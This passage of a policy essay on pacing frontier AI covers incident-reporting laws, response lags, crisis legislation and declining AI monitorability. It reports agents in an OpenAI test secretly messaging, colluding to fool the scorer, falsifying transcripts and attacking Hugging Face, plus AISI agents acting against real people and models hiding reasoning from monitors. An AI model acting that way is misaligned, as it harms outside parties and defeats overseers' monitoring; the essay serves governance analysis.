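| Half | 0.2% | 6% |
| 90 percent | 1% | 25% |
| 99 percent | 9% | 77% |

The sum is the same whether an AI system hides the failures, a company does, or nobody was looking.

Developers mostly look for failures by having one AI model monitor another. The monitor usually reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. This method catches less if models stop writing down the reasoning behind a bad action, or learn to write something harmless instead.

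AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the auditing and monitoring of AI systems, and the investigation of incidents, were likely to change. AISI then used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

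OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies but expect that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

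Findings from a government tester and a leading developer both suggest that *h*, the share of real failures that goes unnoticed, could rise as models become more capable, which is when the regulator most needs it to fall. Neither has measured that share, so their findings don't give a value for *h*.

Six months without a reported incident could mean that models have become safer or that monitors have become worse at catching incidents. A pacing rule that loosened after six such months would loosen in either case.

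Small failures do still come to light, and people act on them. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. Supporters of incident triggers hope the process will go this way. But AISI sells no models and has no competitors, so it had much less to lose by reporting itself than a company would.

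### What companies must report

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents.

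| Law | Time allowed for a report | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |
| EU, Article 73 | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company that supplies or uses the system becomes aware of the incident |

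The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but the incident-reporting deadlines in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the new text, are the same as those in *Article 73* of the earlier act. The main change to incident reporting is that a company that makes both an AI model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the EU's central AI Office instead of a national authority.

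The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth form covers a near miss. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that the developer was deliberately testing for.

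These triggers are high. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, a state emergency official said that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and a break-in would count under that definition even if no one was hurt.

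Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as those used in critical infrastructure, so it would not normally cover a failure inside a company that is testing an unreleased model.

### When a report slows the reporter

None of these laws makes a company slow down merely because it has filed a report. A pacing rule that did would give companies a reason to report less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident leads to a suspension that costs the company $1 billion. If the company stays silent, it has a 20 percent chance of being found out and facing both the suspension and a fine. Silence then costs 0.2 × ($1 billion + the fine) on average. The fine would have to exceed $4 billion for reporting to be cheaper, and SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

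A company can under-report without lying. Its staff might not search hard for failures, or might take weeks to decide whether an odd event counts as an incident. SB 53 makes such under-reporting easier because its 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* stresses that developers in New York must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

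Staying silent about an incident is much riskier for a developer when there is an outside victim, because the victim may disclose it first. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face revealed its own breach on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. But an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, stayed out of the news for months, and Mission Local says the public learned of it from Reuters. When a model sabotages its developer's research, there is no outside victim to report it, and this may be the most important kind of failure to know about when applying a pacing rule.

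American aviation deals with a similar problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintended violations to a confidential system run by NASA. A pacing rule can't copy this fully, because the report is meant to trigger a slowdown. It could, however, slow every frontier company after a serious incident at any of them, so that the company that reported wouldn't fall behind its competitors. That company would still lose time and revenue, and its competitors might privately urge it to say nothing next time.

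Having other people who can report is better protection. SB 53 shields some whistleblowers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. If evaluators had the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, they could report problems themselves. How much they found would depend on what they were allowed to examine. OpenAI's outside investigators looked at only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local says the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

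### From the report to the restriction

A reporting deadline controls only part of the response lag. Shortening it from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days. If damage potential doubles every three months, it grows by about 10 percent in those 12 days. Earlier reporting matters most while an incident is still going on. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and a warning the same week could help other targets. For a rule that limits the pace of development, the delays before and after the report are likely to be longer than the reporting delay itself.

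None of the legal deadlines begins until an incident has been detected. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and it was disclosed about two months later, in July. At the same assumed rate of growth, damage potential would rise by more than half in two months.

The time officials take to decide varies even more. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the law sets no deadline for acting on it, and LawAI finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and outsiders will get only a yearly summary, starting in 2027, with the companies' names removed.

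The EU is stricter on paper. A national authority has seven days from a company's report to take appropriate measures, so an official response should ordinarily come within 22 days of the company learning of an incident, though that response could be a request for more information. If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the rules, it can ask the office to step in, and the office may take up to four months to say whether it will. Damage potential would grow about two and a half times in that time.

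New legislation takes the longest. After the Erika oil spill, governments took more than two years to bring a tighter timetable into force. If officials still have to negotiate the restriction when the incident happens, a lag of 12 months is optimistic. An incident trigger needs a pre-committed response, meaning an action that lawmakers have fixed before the trigger fires.

### One week in March 2020

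Covid-19 gives a measured example of how much a short lag can matter when a danger keeps doubling. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London proposed a trigger in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Britain would close schools and universities and impose social distancing when new Covid-19 patients in intensive care reached a set level, such as 100 a week, and lift these measures when the number fell below 50. In their simulation, the restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time.

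The level of the trigger greatly affected the number of deaths. In one of the central scenarios, with the strictest set of measures, starting restrictions at 60 intensive-care cases a week led to fewer than 10,000 deaths over two years, compared with nearly 40,000 when they started at 400 cases a week.

Intensive-care admissions are reliable but late evidence. Hospitals count them carefully and few severe cases go unnoticed, but patients typically reached intensive care a couple of weeks after infection, and early in the epidemic infections could double several times in that period. Positive tests gave an earlier signal, but in March 2020 Britain was testing so few people that the count missed most infections. AI regulators face much the same choice between waiting for harm, which is hard to dispute, and relying on capability tests, which come sooner but are easier to get wrong.

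The British government announced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that starting it a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even at the top of that range, about 10,000 fewer people would have died. The model assumes that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer of them had seen the danger.

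An epidemic grows by producing more cases, each about as dangerous as the last, whereas the worry about AI is that single incidents will become larger. In both, the harm from a delay depends on how many doublings occur during it. A week's delay in March 2020 roughly doubled the death toll. If the damage potential of AI doubles every three months, a three-month delay would be equivalent to that week, and officials would have no daily count from which to tell that they were late.

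### Setting the threshold by time

Designers of an indicator trigger can allow for the response lag by setting the threshold below the dangerous level. If a measured danger doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, the threshold can be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). With a three-month doubling time, that maximum is about 65 percent of the dangerous level for a 57-day lag and one-sixteenth of it for a 12-month lag.

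The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's enriched uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. Physicists could calculate this production time fairly well from the number and type of centrifuges.

A year of AI progress is harder to calculate because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Suppose the regulator expects four doublings in 12 months and sets the threshold at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, but the doubling time then falls to six weeks. With eight doublings in the year, the danger grows 256-fold instead of 16-fold, so the threshold should have been 16 times lower. A cautious regulator who allowed for this might well conclude, as Westover does, that current models are already inside the margin and that restrictions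 should start now.

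## What political will a crisis brings and how long it lasts

Supporters of incident triggers accept that restrictions will start late partly because they expect a crisis to make them politically possible. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was an early test of that expectation. Over the next five months, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development or more oversight, President Trump signed an accord with six companies, and California sued OpenAI, but Congress passed no law limiting the pace of AI development.

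### The attack and the warning

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, not knowing that some of the tasks were impossible. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they soon organised joint projects to fool the program that scored the test.

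The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. It began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

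The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data, and the inquiry did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

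Amodei called the incident a warning because of what the same behaviour could do in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the incident as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

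### Five months of responses

| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack began | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 17 | AI company staff ask the US government for tools to pace AI | None |
| 4 September | 55 | State lawmakers ask companies to negotiate a pacing framework | None |
| 12 September | 63 | Amodei publishes his three-step plan | None |
| 14 September | 65 | Trump rejects new guardrails | None |
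| 29 September | 80 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | None |
| 4 October | 85 | Trump announces an AI task force | None over companies by itself |
| 16 November | 128 | California sues OpenAI | A court could order remedies |
| 3 December | 145 | The six companies accept dates for audits and controls | None |

State lawmakers who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked companies to agree on a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The companies would negotiate the terms jointly and third parties would verify compliance, according to the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. In their letter, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) explained that AI was likely to advance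 faster than governments could act. So even legislators who had passed AI laws turned to a voluntary agreement when they wanted quick action.

Amodei's main competitor, OpenAI head Sam Altman, supported his essay. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", the Associated Press reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked for the government's help with international coordination. The article lists Elon Musk among the other technology leaders who wanted more government oversight.

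Company leaders had treated the incident as evidence of danger. Trump answered their warnings two days after the essay, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump told a technology conference by speakerphone that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

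Two weeks later Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
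- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

These are sensible precautions against another attack like the one in July, but a company could satisfy all four layers and build its next model as fast as before. The accord created no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

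Trump's position on AI guardrails changed less than it seemed to. On 13 September, the day before he called the fears a hoax, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he was not against some guardrails. On 4 October he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In early November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). He added that he didn't want rules to leave the US far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

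California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court might eventually make OpenAI pay or change its practices, but a lawsuit against one company is a slow and indirect way to set the pace of an industry.

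The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now promised to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

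If the damage potential of AI doubled every three months, it would grow nearly fivefold between the attack and 31 January. Amodei's window for a far more damaging swarm begins about six weeks later.

### What the incident caused

The attack by OpenAI's agents cannot alone be credited with everything on this list. Some of the responses clearly depended on it, such as METR's inquiry and California's lawsuit. It probably also influenced what the accord covers, since a general safety agreement would be unlikely to list "do not hack other systems" near the top unless models had recently done so. But Mascellino notes that Anthropic had also reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident too. Basu describes the accord as a response to a run of safety failures.

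Federal policy had also started to change well before July, in response to a demonstrated capability and before anyone had reported a serious accident. The Center for American Progress traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. In June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* dates the executive order on voluntary reviews of new models to 2 June. That order had already called for a review framework before the attack, though officials reportedly finished it afterwards, in early August.

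Faster AI progress may explain the calls for pacing better than the attack does. Stan dates the staff letter to twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but Anthropic had already made a similar suggestion in June. Amodei's essay put the speed of AI progress ahead of the attack. The state lawmakers cited both the attack and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The attack may have persuaded more people to sign the letter or made the essay more urgent, but the argument for pacing had already begun.

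The midterm elections seem at least as good an explanation for Trump's friendlier remarks in November as the attack four months earlier. He made the remarks within a week of the elections, which the Democrats won. By September many voters opposed new data centres, and others worried about jobs and their children's education, concerns that have little to do with agents escaping from a test. The Associated Press called AI a political liability for Trump.

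The July incident probably brought audits and oversight forward and focused them on hacking. There is little sign that it made the federal government more willing to slow AI. But nobody died in it, and politicians may respond quite differently to an attack that shuts down hospitals.

Legislators may also respond to a crisis by loosening the rules. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) found that a mass shooting in an American state increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by 15 percent. Under Republican legislatures, it increased the number of laws loosening gun restrictions by 75 percent. Under Democratic legislatures, it had no significant effect on the laws passed. A shock gets legislators to act on what they already believed. After a serious AI attack, one party might want to restrict frontier models while the other might want American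 companies to build better defensive ones as fast as possible.

### The dispute over laws made in a crisis

Legal scholars disagree about whether to welcome strict laws produced by a crisis, and their best-known dispute concerns two American financial laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts and audits after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reformed banking after the 2008 financial crisis.

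*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by Roberta Romano of Yale, attacks the Act. Congress had passed it in a hurry, with share prices falling and an election approaching. Romano argues that Congress adopted remedies advocates had promoted for years without seriously asking whether they would have prevented the frauds. For example, the Act barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, although most of the available studies had found no link between such consulting and worse audits.

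Romano turned this into a general argument in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). A financial crisis forces legislators to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt whatever proposal is ready, and it fits the problem badly. Once it is law, the many veto points in American government make it hard to correct, even after better evidence arrives. Romano proposed that crisis laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them, and that regulators be able to grant waivers to try out alternatives on a small scale.

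John Coffee of Columbia replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). The paper starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Banks are the small group and investors and taxpayers are the large one, so in ordinary years the banks get their way. After a crash, public anger briefly outweighs the banks' advantage and reform becomes possible. Then the anger fades, and the industry weakens the reform through lobbying, delayed rules and tight budgets for regulators. Coffee called this cycle the "regulatory sine curve".

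If Coffee is right, an expiry date helps the opponents of reform, because it schedules the decisive vote for a time when the public has lost interest but the industry is still paying attention. Waiting for a calmer moment to legislate is no better, because nothing passes in calm moments. Coffee also worried less than Romano about overreach, because agencies tend to soften a harsh statute when they write the detailed rules.

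Romano's diagnosis seems to fit AI well. In early September, METR's investigators still had incomplete data on the July attack, so a legislator drafting a bill that week would have been guessing at its causes. Coffee's theory fits less well. Frontier companies are a small, rich group with a lot to lose, but in 2026 some of their leaders were asking for limits while the president resisted. It is unclear whether those leaders would still ask for limits that cost their companies money.

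### What happened to the two laws

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001; WorldCom's fraud disclosed, June 2002 | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 |
| Enacted | 30 July 2002 | 21 July 2010 |
| Early weakening by Congress | July 2010: small listed companies permanently exempt from an outside audit of their financial controls | December 2014: repeal of most of a rule that would have moved some derivatives trading out of insured banks |
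| Later weakening by Congress | April 2012: newly listed companies exempt from the same audit for up to five years | May 2018: threshold for automatic stricter supervision raised from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion |

It took a second scandal, after Enron, to produce Sarbanes-Oxley. In April 2002, the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill. A tougher one had just left committee in the Senate when WorldCom disclosed its fraud on 25 June. The Senate passed it 97–0 three weeks later, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 30 July. Because the tougher bill was already written and its sponsor chaired the committee, the case offers limited support to anyone who sees the White House Accord as a mild first response and expects a second shock to produce a tougher pacing law.

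Both columns of the table show the decline that Coffee describes. Small companies never had to comply with the rule on outside audits of their controls, because the financial regulator kept postponing it until Congress exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. A law passed in response to one crisis thus weakened the law passed after the previous one. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its own review the next month, the Federal Reserve found that the weaker standards adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision, though it also blamed the bank's managers and its own slow supervisors.

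Still, Sarbanes-Oxley survived almost intact despite fierce criticism, according to *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 papers by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan. The Act's costs were large and fell hardest on smaller companies, which supports part of Romano's complaint, but they declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but even after twelve years the researchers could not say with confidence that the Act was the reason, or whether it had done more good than harm overall. A review of an AI law after two or three years would probably be even less conclusive.

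### What an expiry date does

A law's survival can depend heavily on whether it expires or continues by default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some years after a crisis the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 60 percent chance of supporting a good law. If the law expires unless all three renew it, its chance of surviving is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If it stays in force unless all three agree to repeal it, its chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent.

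If each of them has a 40 percent chance of supporting a bad law, the law survives 6 percent of the time with an expiry date and 78 percent without one.

| | Survives with an expiry date | Survives without one |
|---|---|---|
| Good law (60 percent support) | 22% | 94% |
| Bad law (40 percent support) | 6% | 78% |

The bottom row supports Romano and the top row supports Coffee. The expiry date removes nearly all the bad laws, but also most of the good ones. The true gaps are probably smaller, because real politicians don't decide independently and a party that controls all three institutions can do what it wants.

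Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in September 1994 and let the ban lapse in September 2004, as Coffee would predict. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse only in 2020. In that case the organised interest was the government's own security agencies, which wanted renewal. An expiry date seems to favour whoever is better organised when the date comes, and for a limit on AI development that would probably be the companies it restricts.

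### How long attention lasts

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which the public takes up a problem and then loses interest. At first only experts worry about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that something can be done. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then gradually declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored. In the final stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

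The third stage came early for AI pacing. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, shares slipped as investors considered how slower development would affect demand for chips and data centres. That same day, Trump warned the country not to "kill the Golden Goose".

Downs thought the problems most likely to go through the whole cycle had three features. Most people don't suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they don't stay exciting for long. The July attack has the first two, since it hurt almost nobody and AI benefits at least a powerful minority. The third is doubtful, because swarms of agents hacking companies make more dramatic news than air pollution, and new incidents keep happening. Attention to AI may therefore fall more slowly than Downs would expect, or return more often.

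How long a crisis holds attention depends on what researchers measure. *Dynamics and biases of online attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) found that Wikipedia page views about an aircraft crash fell sharply within about a week, and that the speed of the fall didn't depend on how many people had died. Changes in behaviour can last longer. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in an American community rose by about 9 percent after a large flood and took roughly nine years to return to normal.

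Neither study measures a legislature's willingness to pass a law, though the gun study comes closer because it measures an effect on bills over a year. Together they suggest that a regulator has days of close public attention and perhaps a year of political interest. METR published its report 46 days after the attack began, which was quick for an inquiry of that size but long after readers would normally have lost interest in a plane crash.

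But Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes governments create during the burst of enthusiasm usually outlive it, and keep having some effect after public attention fades. If the AI companies do hire auditors by the end of December, those auditors may matter more in 2028 than anything Trump or Amodei said in September.

### What to draft before the next crisis

A short window is useful only if the slow work, starting with the investigation, is already done. METR has listed what independent investigators should find out, including which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A law could require both. American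 air crash investigators already publish two reports, usually a preliminary one within about a month and a final one a year or more later.

The law would also have to specify what investigators may see. OpenAI let METR in voluntarily, set the dates under review and could redact non-public information. METR says that, apart from the exceptions marked in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. But METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, proposed making such investigations compulsory above a severity fixed in advance. Investigators would then be freer to criticize a company, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

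Drafting the response early answers part of Romano's objection, because it gives legislators time to match restrictions to kinds of failure. For example, stolen model weights could lead to tighter security, while sabotage of safety research could stop the use of the model involved. Legislators still can't foresee every incident, so a cautious draft would make the immediate restriction narrow and short, based on the preliminary facts, and leave the decision to lift, extend or replace it until the full report is available.

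Companies that want to slow down together also need legal permission. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support. The state lawmakers' pacing framework would have competitors negotiate how fast to develop their products, a kind of discussion that antitrust lawyers tell their clients to avoid. If nobody has drafted an exemption before a crisis, the companies could spend the period of political will arguing about whether they may meet.

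The Romano–Coffee dispute bears on how to end the restriction, but a drafter can set different defaults for different parts of the law. The emergency limit on development could expire on a set date unless officials justify extending it, which addresses the danger of a hasty restriction lasting for years. The reporting duties and the investigators' access could stay until Congress repeals them, because an industry would otherwise quietly weaken them and the next decision depends on them. A scheduled review with a guaranteed vote would give critics a chance to challenge the law without letting it lapse through inaction.

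Even after a bill is drafted, Congress still has to pass it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, found three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress in early December, none of them law. The president signed Sarbanes-Oxley 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure, but a bill had already cleared committee and no senator voted against it. Dodd-Frank took 22 months from the failure of Lehman Brothers. Even the faster of these timelines would add five weeks to the response lag, and it required a president willing to sign. A pacing bill probably would not have had that support in September 2026.

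## Whether dates and triggers hold when they begin to bind

If Congress passes a pacing law, or the frontier companies agree on a pacing rule among themselves, the limits may be easy to follow at first. Once they stop a company from doing something valuable, the people who made the commitment, or their successors, have to decide again whether to keep it.

### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

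The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent because it is the best policy when the government announces it but no longer the best when the government has to act on it.

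A model with two periods shows where the conflict comes from. Let S be society's payoff, x₁ and x₂ what the public does in each period, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policies. What people do first depends partly on the policy they expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and then x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). By the second period x₁ is history, and the government chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

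A government planning from the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the value of the promise, or how much people's earlier behaviour improves because they expect the policy. By the second period, the government can no longer gain that benefit by keeping its word.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government promises to halt any company whose new model is dangerous and lacks adequate protections. Building the protections in time costs $2 billion. If the company hasn't built them, a halt costs the country $6 billion, while letting the company continue causes $4 billion of harm on average. The threat is the best policy if the company believes it, because the company then builds the protections and the total cost is $2 billion. But if the company doesn't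 build them, the government does better by letting it continue. A company that foresees this can skip the protections, saving $2 billion and leaving the country with $4 billion of expected harm.

If a halt would cost the company $5 billion, preparing is worthwhile as long as the company thinks the chance that the government will impose one is above 40 percent (2/5). Each promise the government breaks lowers the company's estimate for the next one.

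A plan is time-inconsistent if its makers would abandon it even when everything turned out as they expected. Changing a rule because of new information is therefore not time-inconsistent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids time inconsistency in theory, but only if the regulator cares solely about the good of society. Real amendments usually reflect both new information and the temptation to escape the rule, and the people making them have an incentive to attribute them to new information.

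### The European Union's dates for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 with a timetable for its duties. Systems on its high-risk list, such as those used in hiring or policing, had to comply from 2 August 2026. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, had another year. The timetable shows what can happen to fixed dates in an AI law as they approach, though it doesn't limit the pace of frontier development.

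In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the fixed start dates with a condition. The duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products. They would start no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The Parliament and the member governments kept those final dates but dropped the condition. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that they formally adopted the text in June 2026. The high-risk list now applies 16 months later than first planned, and the rules for products 12 months later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old dates.

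The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as its reasons that the standards for how companies should comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on high-risk systems, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, which cites Euractiv.

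These are reasonable grounds for a delay, since a company can't easily follow a standard that nobody has written. But the authorities were partly responsible for the lateness, and the companies that gained from it had little reason to push for faster work. The Commission's condition could have made this worse, because each month of delay in the standards would have delayed the duties too, up to the final dates. With fixed dates, legislators will have to pass another law if the standards are late again.

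The delay will also have effects after 2028. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change significantly. The postponement gives companies more than a year longer to qualify for this exception.

Other dates in the Act held. Its bans on certain practices began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. A ban needs less preparation than a duty to pass an assessment that somebody still has to design, and in this respect a waiting period for frontier models is closer to a ban.

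### Anthropic's promise to stop

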